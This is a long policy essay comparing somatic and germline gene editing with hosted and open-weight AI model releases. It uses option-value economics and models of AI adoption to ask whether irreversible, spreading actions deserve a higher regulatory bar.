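# Irreversibility as a Criterion for Governing AI: Lessons from Germline Editing

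## Gene editing, AI models and the question of what can be undone

Gene editing means deliberately changing the DNA in living cells. A change to a patient's blood cells ends with that patient, but if an edited embryo grows into a child, that child can pass the change to later generations. Medical rules allow gene editing in patients but mostly forbid it in embryos that will become people.

There seems to be a similar contrast in artificial intelligence. If a company keeps an AI model on its own computers and lets customers use it over the internet, it can later change the model or switch it off. The company can also publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download, but it then can't delete the copies people have made.

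The question is whether rules for AI should be stricter for actions that nobody can undo and whose effects spread, and whether such rules can work. Publishing a model's weights is the obvious example. Another is letting AI systems change themselves or help build their successors, because a fault introduced then may carry over into later models.

### Body cells and the germline

*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), by the US National Academies and the Royal Society, defines a somatic cell as any cell other than a reproductive cell or its precursor. Skin, liver and blood cells are somatic, and a change to their DNA disappears when the person dies. The germline is the line of cells that leads to eggs and sperm. An egg and a sperm fuse to make an embryo, so a change to the DNA of either can pass to the next generation.

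CRISPR, the best-known editing tool, comes from a bacterial defense against viruses. A guide RNA leads an enzyme, usually Cas9, to the place to cut. The guide is a small molecule with a stretch of about 20 bases (the chemical letters of the genetic code) that matches the target DNA. The enzyme cuts both strands, and the cell then repairs the break, a step the editors cannot fully control. Most often the cell rejoins the ends and adds or drops a few letters, which tends to disable the gene. Less often it copies in a new sequence from a template the editors supplied. A newer method, base editing, swaps one letter for another without cutting both strands.

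The same gene edit has to meet a higher technical standard when its effects can spread. Disabling a gene is often enough to treat a patient, and the National Academies and the Royal Society accept this in somatic treatment even when the resulting sequence is very rare in people, because the change stays in one tissue of one person. They reject it for embryos, at least in any first uses, because the altered gene would be in every tissue and might pass to descendants. In those first uses, they would allow only edits that change a disease-causing variant into a common one known to be harmless.

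Casgevy, a treatment for sickle cell disease, is an example of somatic editing. People with the disease inherit a mutation that bends their red blood cells into a crescent, and the bent cells block blood vessels and cause severe pain. In December 2023 Casgevy became the first CRISPR treatment approved by the FDA, the US drug regulator. Doctors collect the patient's blood stem cells and edit them outside the body so that they produce more of a form of hemoglobin normally found in the fetus. After high-dose chemotherapy clears the patient's bone marrow, doctors return the edited cells in a single infusion. In a trial without a comparison group, 29 of the 31 patients who had been followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe crisis caused by blocked vessels. The edit does not change patients' eggs or sperm, so they can still pass the sickle mutation to their children.

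Casgevy is hard to reverse because chemotherapy removes the patient's old marrow and the edited cells grow in its place. Unlike embryo editing, though, it affects only one person, who can usually consent beforehand. The medical rule therefore seems to depend at least as much on whether an action's effects spread to other people as on whether it can be undone.

### Why an edit to one cell reaches the whole body

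An embryo begins as a zygote, the single cell formed when an egg and a sperm fuse. Every cell of the later body descends from it by division, and each division copies the DNA. If an edit is in place before the first division, every cell inherits it, including those that will make eggs or sperm. This is why the Innovative Genomics Institute, a research institute in California, counts editing an early embryo as germline editing in its glossary entry *germ cells*.

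The edit does not always reach every cell. If the editing tool is still active after the first division, it may change one cell and miss another, making the embryo a mosaic of different genomes. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) injected a base editor into human eggs together with the sperm. They took 46 samples from the 12 embryos that developed furthest. The edit appeared in 39 samples, but it had changed both copies of the gene in only 17. The other 22 had one edited copy or a mixture of cells. All the samples came from the outer layer that becomes the placenta, so they may not match the cells that become the body.

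A separate team got more complete results but also more damage. It edited fertilized eggs before the first division, and the change persisted in all the daughter cells, according to Columbia University's September 2026 news release, *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos*. The team also found unplanned changes elsewhere, including the loss of large pieces of chromosome, and its leader, Dieter Egli, concluded that the method is not yet safe for clinical use. Bower and colleagues had found no lost chromosome material and very few stray edits, but they were working on a different gene and checked the chromosomes in only 23 samples from five embryos, too few to rule out a rare deletion.

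Testing an embryo before use would not show the full result of an edit, which would become clear only in a living child. A clinic can remove only a few cells to test, and the National Academies and the Royal Society know of no method that could check every cell without destroying the embryo.

An edit to an embryo becomes heritable only if the embryo is transferred to a womb and a child is born. British law does not currently allow that transfer, as the University of Cambridge noted when it announced the work by Bower's team. The team grew its embryos for at most six and a half days and then let them perish.

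Inheritance also limits how fast an edit spreads. A person with one edited copy of a gene has a one-in-two chance of passing it to each child. If every couple has two children and only this family carries the edit, an average of one of the carrier's two children will inherit it, and one of the four grandchildren, who each have a one-in-four chance. An edit that neither helps nor harms its carriers can therefore last for a very long time or die out by chance, but the average number of carriers does not grow from one generation to the next.

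### Weights, copies and successors

The AI models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous number of examples so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of research written by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The trained weights are a computer file, so copying them costs next to nothing.

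Fine-tuning means training a finished model on additional data, for instance on medical images so that it interprets scans better. It needs far less computing power than the original training. It can also remove a model's safeguards, as when someone retrains a model on examples of the harmful answers its developer had trained it not to give.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation requires the teacher's outputs but not its weights, so it works even when the weights are secret.

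A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through an app or through software that sends it requests. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. It is usually not fully "open source", because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data. Some arrangements fall between hosted and open-weight, such as when a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

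When someone finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, the provider can repair it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it. Bengio and colleagues write that published weights "cannot be recalled". Websites can stop offering a model for download, which deters casual users but does not affect the copies people already have. The provider of a hosted model keeps its control only if nobody steals the weights. As of December 2025, no such theft had been publicly confirmed, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that today's data centers could withstand the most capable attackers.

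Self-modification is a change that an AI system makes to its own weights, code, instructions or memory. The change can be minor or dramatic. AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, often have a memory they can write to, and an agent that acts next week on a note it wrote today has modified itself slightly. A successor is a later model that an earlier one helped to design, train or supply with data. Successors are already common. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek used the outputs of its R1 model to fine-tune other models.

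Unlike doctors, AI developers can save a copy of a system before it changes and return to that copy if something goes wrong. Engineers call this a rollback. A rollback does not undo what the system did in the meantime or correct a successor that has already learned from the faulty version.

### How far the comparison carries

Published comparisons of gene editing with AI mostly concern how well scientists regulate themselves. In *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, the biologists Baltimore and Lovell-Badge discuss the international summits they helped to lead, which declared clinical germline editing irresponsible. They ask what such declarations achieved, given that the Chinese researcher He Jiankui went ahead anyway in 2018. For AI, they recommend guiding principles on its use in research, but they do not sort AI models by whether anyone can withdraw them.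 Applying the distinction between somatic and germline editing to model release and self-modification is therefore largely an inference. A hosted model appears to resemble a somatic edit, while an open-weight release, or a flaw that passes from a model to its successor, appears to resemble a heritable one. This analogy needs testing because the two fields differ in ways that matter.

Some of the moral reasons for the germline rule do not apply to published model weights. An edited embryo becomes a person who never agreed to the edit, and it would be wrong for a regulator to recall that person like a product, even if it could find them. Copies of a model are files, and the obstacle to deleting them is the practical difficulty of finding them all.

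Open model weights, however, can spread much faster than heritable edits. An edit passes down one human generation at a time and, on average, becomes no more common, whereas people can make any number of exact copies of a model file within hours of its release. If spread justifies a stricter rule, the case for one is stronger for open weights than for germline editing.

A ban on open weights would also deprive more people of benefits than a ban on heritable editing. According to the National Academies and the Royal Society, couples whose every child would inherit a serious single-gene disease are very rare. Most couples at risk have other options, such as testing embryos from in vitro fertilization and choosing an unaffected one, so a ban on heritable editing deprives few people of a healthy child of their own. A ban on open weights would take something from the many people who already benefit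 from them, including researchers who cannot afford to train a model, speakers of languages that large companies neglect, and users who do not want to send private data to someone else's server.

Deciding where a rule should draw the line is also harder for AI. A law on germline editing can apply to a single event, the transfer of an edited embryo to a womb. A model's abilities can leave a company's control through publication, through theft, or gradually through distillation, and a rule about publication would cover only the first.

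Limits on releasing model weights need fuller compliance than limits on heritable editing. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge concede that the world has no means of monitoring heritable editing everywhere, and that He Jiankui's experiment showed how easy it is to do, if badly. They know of no further attempts, but are reluctant to credit the summit statements for that. A medical rule can still work despite an occasional breach, because each breach involves a few children in one place. But a single developer in one country can release a model's weights to anyone with an internet connection.

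## What it means for an action to be irreversible

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects in time to matter and without unacceptable sacrifice. Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and people who agree on the facts may still disagree about what sacrifice is acceptable or how soon the effects must be undone.

Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, examined 91 scientific articles that relied on the idea of irreversibility, reversibility or both, and about three-quarters gave no definition. Some articles used "irreversible" for changes that nobody could ever reverse, such as an extinction. Others used it for changes that nobody could reverse within a period people care about, which varies widely. Two influential climate studies distinguish a "political" horizon of less than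 a century from an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years.

*The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) also separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and considers whether each only describes a change or partly judges it. The definition above partly judges, because an engineer can estimate what undoing a change would require, but whether that is acceptable is a value judgment.

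### The objection that everything is irreversible

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Irreversibility* (2010) that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time flows in one direction. In an earlier working paper's examples, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a couple who spend July in Greece can't spend that July anywhere else. If that is enough to make an act irreversible, a rule that is stricter for irreversible acts is stricter for everything, including doing nothing.

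The working paper *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how we describe it. A government can't change the fact that it built a highway in May, but it can remove the highway later. It is therefore more useful to ask whether an act's effects can be reversed.

The opposite puzzle is that perhaps nothing is irreversible, since with enough time, energy and money people could in principle undo the effects of almost any change. Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, answer both puzzles by asking for whom a change is reversible. If a village's fertile soil washes away, soil can form again over geological time, but the loss is reversible for the villagers only if they can get fertile soil back with the means they have, while they still need it.

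This seems right, but it means "irreversible" is incomplete on its own. Anyone who uses the word in a rule has to say which effect they mean, who would undo it and by when. A company that has published a model's weights can delete its own copy in seconds, but people worry about strangers being able to run the model, and the company can't end that.

### What makes an effect harder to undo

The economist Aviel Verbruggen considers a change reversible to the extent that people can keep a system working properly or restore it to working order. Reversibility comes in degrees, with absolute irreversibility at the far end. *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) uses three variables to place a change on that scale: how long its effects last, what it costs to undo them, and whether something else can replace what was lost. For rules about AI, it helps to consider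 cost, time, who can undo the change, and what counts as restoring the old state.

How reversible an action is depends most obviously on the cost of undoing it. Sunstein notes that people can often return developed land to something like its original condition, though this may be very expensive. But no amount of money can bring back people killed by air pollution. Most cases lie between these two.

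Time matters because an action can take much longer to undo than to do. The loss of Greenland's ice is technically reversible, but according to Global Tipping Points' *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), the ice would take far longer to regrow than it is taking to melt, and the climate would have to become colder than it was before industrialization. Delay can also rule out a remedy. Nuclear waste buried deep underground is fairly easy to retrieve at first, but retrieval gets harder as engineers seal in the packages and fill the tunnels, and it is no longer realistic once they close the site.

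The same change may be reversible for one party and not for another. Pols and Romijn describe a threshold beyond which individuals can't repair a loss without their community's help, and another beyond which the community needs a government's help. Earlier losses lower these thresholds. A community that has just lost its savings may be unable to recover from a setback that it could once have managed.

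Whether an action is reversible also depends on what counts as restoring the old state. If someone breaks your snail tongs and buys you a new pair, you have lost very little, because you only wanted the tongs for eating snails. Pols and Romijn contrast this with a community's sacred grove, which nobody can replace by planting other trees. Sometimes people can do something about a loss, but "it is not enough", as Sunstein (2018) writes in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*.

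Software might look like the easy case, since computers can store exact copies. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied the actions of AI agents that edit files, change databases and send messages, and they set three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever took the action can put that state back without another person's help.
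- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

Even with a perfect backup, undoing an action can erase legitimate changes made since. In one experiment, an agent edited a text file and someone else then made legitimate changes to it. Restoring the saved file brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. Merging the versions preserved both when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but could not resolve overlapping changes. A company that rolls back an AI model may face a similar problem if its customers have built products around the newer version.

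Waghmare and Sufi also tried to rate 536 software tools on a five-level scale of reversibility. Sufi reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Of the 148 resulting ratings, only 75 matched the draft ratings and 67 were higher, meaning harder to undo. Because the review was not independent, it is weak evidence about which ratings are correct. But some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result and who could repair it. Those assumptions are unlikely to be obvious for a model release if they are unclear for a single software command.

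### Four things to keep separate

Risk specialists have long treated irreversibility as one consideration among several. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, list it alongside the amount of damage, its geographic spread, how long it lasts and whether it violates people's interests or values. People arguing about AI tend to conflate these considerations, and four distinctions seem especially important.

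The first distinction is between undoing an action's effects and withdrawing the decision behind it. A decision is revocable if whoever made it can withdraw it, whatever has happened in the meantime. (Verbruggen's "revocability" is broader and includes the cost of undoing the action.) *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an e-mail that is recalled after its recipient has read it. The nuclear industry has separate words for the two ideas. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency uses "reversibility" for the ability to change earlier decisions about a waste site and "retrievability" for the ability to get the waste out. Bergen, who examined plans for such sites, argues that a technology is reversible only if people can both stop using it and undo its unwanted results.

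Stopping can itself be difficult. Bergen describes how money already spent, regulations and professional habits can commit a country to one way of handling its waste long before much of it is underground. Similarly, the provider of a hosted model can switch it off at any moment, but may be very reluctant to if hospitals and banks have come to rely on it.

Irreversibility is also different from severity. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody thinks wisdom teeth need special protection. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but doesn't make a trivial one serious. Some irreversible changes are good, and Pols and Romijn give education as an example. A harm that somebody later repairs or compensates for can still be terrible while it lasts.

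Propagation is the spread of an action's effects to copies, descendants or people beyond those first affected. It often makes an action harder to undo, because the effects have to be reversed in more places. But an action can be irreversible without propagating, as when a permanent change stays in one body, and a change that reaches millions of computers can still be easy to reverse.

Finally, people can consent to permanent changes, as patients do when they agree to an amputation. They can also be wronged by an action whose effects are temporary, as when a doctor secretly gives a patient a sedative that wears off by evening.

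### Sorting the examples

The table sorts the main examples by whether anyone can undo them and whether they spread.

| | Hard or impossible to undo | Someone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly contained** | Somatic edit, such as Casgevy | Hosted model |
| **Spreads** | Heritable edit; open-weight release (provisionally) | Software update with rollback |

A software company that sends a faulty update to millions of computers can send the previous version the next day. That restores the software, but not any work people lost in the meantime. The hosted model is in the right-hand column because its provider can withdraw it, and it is only "mostly" contained because its answers leave the provider's systems.

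Open weights are in the same cell of the table as heritable edits because people can copy the weights freely and the developer cannot recall the copies. This placement is provisional, because a copy may not matter much if nobody runs it or newer models have made it pointless. The table also leaves out severity and consent, so it doesn't show that open weights and heritable edits are equally dangerous. A small, weak model with published weights would be in the same cell as a very dangerous one.

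### Three hard cases

An edit made to an embryo lasts for life, so it is irreversible, but it never spreads if the person has no children. In hindsight, such an edit belongs in the same category as Casgevy. But a regulator has to decide before the embryo is in the womb, decades before anyone knows whether that person will have children. It therefore has to classify an action by its possible consequences and how likely they are.

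The same case shows that it matters who has to undo an action. A carrier with one edited copy of the gene could have children by in vitro fertilization and choose embryos that had not inherited the edit, so it may be easier to stop the edit from passing down the family than to remove it from the first person's body. But the carrier would have to go through the treatment to reverse a decision that someone else made.

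In the second case, a company withdraws a hosted model after other developers have trained their own models on its outputs. The withdrawal fully ends access to the original model but doesn't remove the abilities the other models gained from it. To remove those, someone would have to identify the models and persuade each owner to retrain or delete them. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, outsiders have received the changed state and acted on it.

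A hosted model can therefore change position in the table while it is in use. On the model's first day, the provider can undo nearly everything, but it can undo less with each month of outputs, just as the waste becomes harder to retrieve as the tunnels fill. The provider still has far more control than it would after publishing the weights, because it can stop supplying new outputs and repair the original. But this is a difference of degree, and a rule that labels every hosted model "reversible" at launch will be wrong about some of them later.

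The last case is a company deleting the only copy of a model. This may be the most clearly irreversible of the three actions, even though nothing spreads and perhaps nobody is hurt. The company could train a replacement at great expense, but it would be unlikely to get the same weights again, since training normally starts from random numbers. A replacement that performed as well would satisfy most customers, but not a researcher who wanted to know why the old model behaved as it did.

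At least one developer has taken steps to avoid this loss. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include future research, users' attachment to particular models and, more speculatively, the welfare of the models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and can reverse that step for as long as it has the weights.

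Avoiding irreversible actions is not always the cautious choice with AI. If a regulator ordered a company to destroy a dangerous model, the deletion would be irreversible. Publishing the model's weights would also be irreversible, because nobody could recall every copy, but those copies would protect the model from being lost.

### What separates somatic from germline editing

Medicine does not rule out a gene edit just because it is permanent. Casgevy, an approved treatment, permanently edits a patient's blood stem cells. A germline edit differs because descendants may inherit it, and because neither they nor the first person to carry it could have agreed to it.

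Parents can agree to permanent treatment for a child who is too young to decide, and doctors accept this, so missing consent alone doesn't explain why germline editing looks different. The child is already alive and ill, and the effects of the treatment end with the child. The difference seems to come from the combination of missing consent and effects that spread to descendants, and permanence makes both worse. If a descendant could remove an unwanted edit by taking a pill, it would matter much less that the edit was heritable.

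For AI, the medical rule mainly supports special caution about actions that are hard to undo and that spread to people who had no say. It gives little support to a general rule against irreversible actions, which would cover Casgevy as well as the deletion of an old model.

Even then, only part of the reasoning applies to open weights. Consent helps distinguish the two kinds of editing, but it doesn't distinguish open-weight models from hosted ones in the same way. If a criminal uses an AI model to defraud someone, the victim never agreed to the model's release, whether the criminal downloaded the weights or paid for a subscription. The case for treating open weights more strictly has to rest on how far they spread, the developer's loss of control, and evidence that these make serious harm more likely or harder to stop.

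## The argument for a higher bar when a choice cannot be undone

Setting a higher bar for irreversible actions means asking for stronger evidence of safety before someone takes one than before a reversible action that promises the same benefits. It doesn't mean a ban. The argument for it has five premises:

1. There are actions that nobody can undo.
2. We will know more about their effects later.
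3. Waiting costs less than the option it preserves is worth.
4. People can tell beforehand which actions these are.
5. Someone can enforce a rule that holds them back.

Premise 1 is true of at least some actions, if we allow that irreversibility comes in degrees. Premises 4 and 5 depend on the particular rule, and the obvious evidence for assessing them is the germline rule and He Jiankui's breach of it. Premises 2 and 3 are more general. Economists have studied them since the 1970s, mostly in relation to land development and pollution. Both can fail in ways that matter for AI.

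### Why the chance to learn favors waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) sets out the basic result, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar one the same year. A planner has to decide whether to develop wild land that can't be restored afterwards. She doesn't know how valuable the wilderness will prove to be, but she will know more later. If she waits and learns that it is worth little, she can still build, whereas if she builds first, she can't reverse the decision when she learns that it was precious. A planner who acts on today's best guess, and ignores the fact that she will learn more, is therefore too quick to build, even if she cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

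Economists call the extra value of waiting "quasi-option value", shortened here to "option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company is deciding whether to publish the weights of a new model. If the model is safe, publishing it brings society a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. But there is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case the second period brings a loss of 60 instead. Researchers will find out which it is before the second period starts, whether or not the company has published.

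| Choice | First period | Second period if safe (80%) | Second period if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way back | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Wait, learn, then release if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Release now, withdraw if dangerous | 10 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Wait without learning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An irreversible release is worth 10 + 8 − 12 = 6 on average, from a gain of 10 in the first period, an 80% chance of gaining 10 more in the second, and a 20% chance of losing 60. Waiting one period to learn whether the model is dangerous is worth 8, because the company gives up the first 10 but avoids the expected loss of 12. If the company could withdraw the model as soon as it knew of the danger, releasing at once would be worth 18 and there would be no reason to wait. Two equally risky releases therefore deserve different treatment if only one of them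 can be undone.

The last row shows that irreversibility alone isn't enough to justify waiting. If the company will learn nothing, it will face the same odds in the second period as it does today, an expected gain of 8 against an expected loss of 12. It would then never release, so waiting would be worth nothing. Releasing now is better because the certain gain of 10 in the first period outweighs the expected net loss of 4 in the second.

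In this example the option value is 8, the value of waiting with learning (8) minus the value of waiting without it (0). *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) treats it as a correction for a common mistake. A planner who forgets that she will learn compares 6 from releasing with 0 from waiting, and releases. A tax of 8 on releasing would reduce the 6 to −2, and she would correctly wait. But someone who has already compared 6 with 8 has counted the learning, and shouldn't add option value as a further reason to wait.

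A positive option value does not always justify waiting. If the first-period benefit were above 12, releasing now would be better despite the irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann quote the original paper's statement that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", which the planner still has to weigh against the costs.

Waiting wins here by only 2, and modest changes to the example reverse the answer:

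- Releasing now wins if the chance of danger is below one in six.
- It wins if the researchers would miss a real danger more than one time in six, even if they never raised a false alarm. The company would then sometimes wait, get a clean result and release a dangerous model anyway.
- It wins if a partial recall of the weights could prevent more than a sixth of the loss.

The exact thresholds come from the invented numbers, but the second one gives a reason for caution about premise 2. Knowing more later justifies waiting only if we learn enough to change the decision, and learn it before the harm from waiting exceeds the benefit.

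### When only use reveals the danger

The example also assumed that researchers learn just as much whether or not the company releases the model. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Biologists, for instance, can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone clearing the forest. In dependent learning, only the action itself produces the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann accept that dependent learning strengthens the case for some development, but they think independent learning is more typical of environmental decisions.

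Testing before release can probably reveal only some of an AI model's risks. Testers can ask an unreleased model for instructions to make a weapon, but they can't observe what millions of people would do with it.

If the company can learn whether the model is dangerous only by releasing it, the value of a small trial depends on how many users it takes to reveal the danger. Suppose the company can first give the model to a tenth of its users, who will keep it for good, and that this trial is certain to reveal any danger. The trial is worth 1 + 8 − 1.2 = 7.8, almost as much as waiting for researchers to find out. Suppose instead that the chance of spotting the danger equals the share of users who have the model, so that a trial with a tenth of them would miss it nine times out of ten. The best first step is then to release to about 92% of users, and even that is worth only 6.1, compared with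 6 for releasing to everyone.

A company can run a small trial with a hosted model but not really with published weights, since the first person to download them can pass copies to everyone else. A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights gets some of the early benefit, learns from real use and can still change its mind. This comes close to the third row of the table and is probably the theory's most useful practical suggestion. But the developer may learn about some misuses only after publishing, because users of a hosted model can't strip out its safeguards or run it unmonitored.

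### When better information argues for less caution

Even when learning is independent, expecting to learn doesn't always favor caution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) consider a product that may turn out to be toxic, where the damage depends on how much people have consumed in total. They compare two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to find out more about it, and ask whether that society should consume less today.

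Expecting better information affects how careful a society should be now in two opposite ways. A society that expects it can put off sacrifices until it knows whether they are needed. But because that society will adjust its consumption to the news, it will sometimes end up more exposed to the risk than a society that expects none, which is a reason to be careful now. Gollier and colleagues found that the second effect is larger only if people's prudence (how strongly a riskier future makes them save) is more than twice their risk aversion (how much they dislike a gamble). In one standard family of cases, this condition holds only for people who mind risk less than someone whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income. Adding a constraint that makes early consumption irreversible leaves the comparison basically the same.

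Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues cite the economist Charles Kolstad, who pointed out that if a country buys pollution-control equipment and then learns that the pollution is harmless, it can't quickly get its money back. In *Option Value and Precaution*, Gollier and Treich (2012) conclude that the advice to keep more options open when the future is more uncertain has "a weak economic basis", because effects like these can outweigh the value of flexibility.

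How much this damages the argument about AI depends on the decision. Publishing a model's weights looks fairly close to the case of the wild land, because it is mostly a yes-or-no choice and publishing early removes the option of not publishing later. Society's growing reliance on AI looks more like pollution, because it builds up gradually and the harm may depend on the amount. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also found that some of the standard conclusions need changing when the choice is a matter of degree. The theory therefore supports a higher bar for single irreversible releases better than it supports a slower pace for AI in general.

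### Economic models of how fast to adopt AI

Economists have mostly tried to model the general pace of adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, and the more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage. If the disaster strikes, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

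A planner should adopt the technology in a sector once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the sector will be unable to stop using the technology, and the harm that would result if it couldn't stop. Adoption should therefore be gradual, starting in the sectors where the technology could do the least damage and usually speeding up later.

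If the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. This is partly because the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Also, if the technology could bring enormous benefits for a very long time, a short delay gives up only a small share of them, while a disaster could ruin much more. But sectors where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces should adopt it sooner if it improves faster.

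Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with rough numbers. They assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology improves by 2% a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

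These schedules are very slow, partly because the example begins with the two technologies equally good, so nothing is lost by waiting at first. With these numbers, the model's formula implies that no sector should adopt the new technology for roughly the first 18 years in the slower case, or the first nine in the faster one. A technology that was already better than what it replaced would spread sooner. To some extent, then, the example assumes premise 3 from the start. Acemoglu and Lensman say that there is huge uncertainty about the right values, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

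In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, irreversibility comes from reliance on a technology. They give the example of schools that may be unable to stop using chatbots even after it becomes clear that chatbots harm learning. This can happen even with a hosted AI model. Their argument supports caution about using AI where it would be hard to give up, but it has little direct bearing on publishing weights.

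In the model, private firms would adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for a democracy and still be profitable for social media platforms. One remedy is a tax on each sector's use of the technology, set higher where the sector is more likely to be unable to stop using it. This tax would be based directly on reversibility, but the regulator would need to know a lot about every sector. A simpler alternative, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until a set date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also conclude, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, that an unregulated market is unlikely to deal with AI's risks in the best way for society.

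Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that time alone reveals the danger. He calls this assumption "lab learning" because it implies that people can discover the harms without using the technology. In his two-period model, people discover harms only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

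Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 45% chance of also doing damage of 30 per period. A planner who uses it everywhere for one period expects to lose 3.5, but she will learn for certain whether it is harmful. If she can stop when it is, she has a 55% chance of gaining another 10 in the next period, an expected gain of 5.5. Over the two periods she expects to gain 2, so she should go ahead.

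The table gives Gans's results for the first period, relative to those for a planner who can't learn at all. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI on the present odds, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Only use reveals harm** | Adopt faster | Optimist: slower. Mild pessimist: faster |
| **Testing reveals harm without use** | No change | Optimist: slower. Pessimist: no change |

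Gans's model weakens the case for a higher bar less than one might expect. When adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner slows down however she learns about harm, because she might be stuck with a harmful technology. The planner who speeds up is the mild pessimist, who would otherwise have adopted no AI and now tries a little to see what happens. The model does undermine the idea that uncertainty about harm is always a reason to delay. In the model, when adoption is reversible, that uncertainty is never a reason to delay and is often a reason to adopt faster.

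Which kind of learning is more realistic probably depends on the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can often recognize a misuse before the technology is widely used. Gans replies that laboratory tests work well when conditions outside the laboratory are much the same, as with many drugs, and less well when the result depends on how people respond. Generative AI may discourage students at first, for instance, and later give them new ways to learn. Its effects on schools, jobs and public debate seem to depend mostly on how people respond. Laboratory tests seem better suited to finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which is also the sort of danger for which the irreversibility of open weights matters most. So premise 2 is more plausible for that danger, provided the tests are good.

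A regulator can also reduce the damage instead of trying to predict it. Gans suggests investing in cybersecurity, retraining and trusted sources of information, and observes that a planner who invests more in such defenses has less need to learn before acting. The same is true in the release example, where the company should release the model now if better defenses cut the possible loss from 60 to below 50.

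### The precautionary principle

Governments have put a similar idea into law as the precautionary principle. The version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. That wording gives regulators little guidance on how much precaution to take, and Gollier and colleagues call the principle "devoid of practical content".

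Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) offers a more definite version of the argument, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, which is based on option value. Under this principle, when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. In a later paper, Sunstein describes this as paying a premium to freeze the present situation while new information comes in. He has a separate principle for catastrophes, which calls for special precautions against the worst case.

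The example suggests how large an insurance premium is worth paying. If the company has no way to withdraw the model, its best choice is to wait, which is worth 8. A reliable way to withdraw it would raise the value of the best choice to 18, so the company could justify paying up to 10 for one. If delay is the only precaution available, the premium is the first period's benefit, which is worth giving up only if it is no more than 12.

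Irreversible losses can lie on both sides of a choice, a serious objection that Sunstein raises to his own principle. Emissions may permanently damage the climate, but a country that closes its power stations early can't recover what it spent on them. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, but so is the harm to a patient who is diagnosed later because a local hospital couldn't download the model. If the principle means avoiding every irreversible loss, it requires us both to publish the weights and to withhold them.

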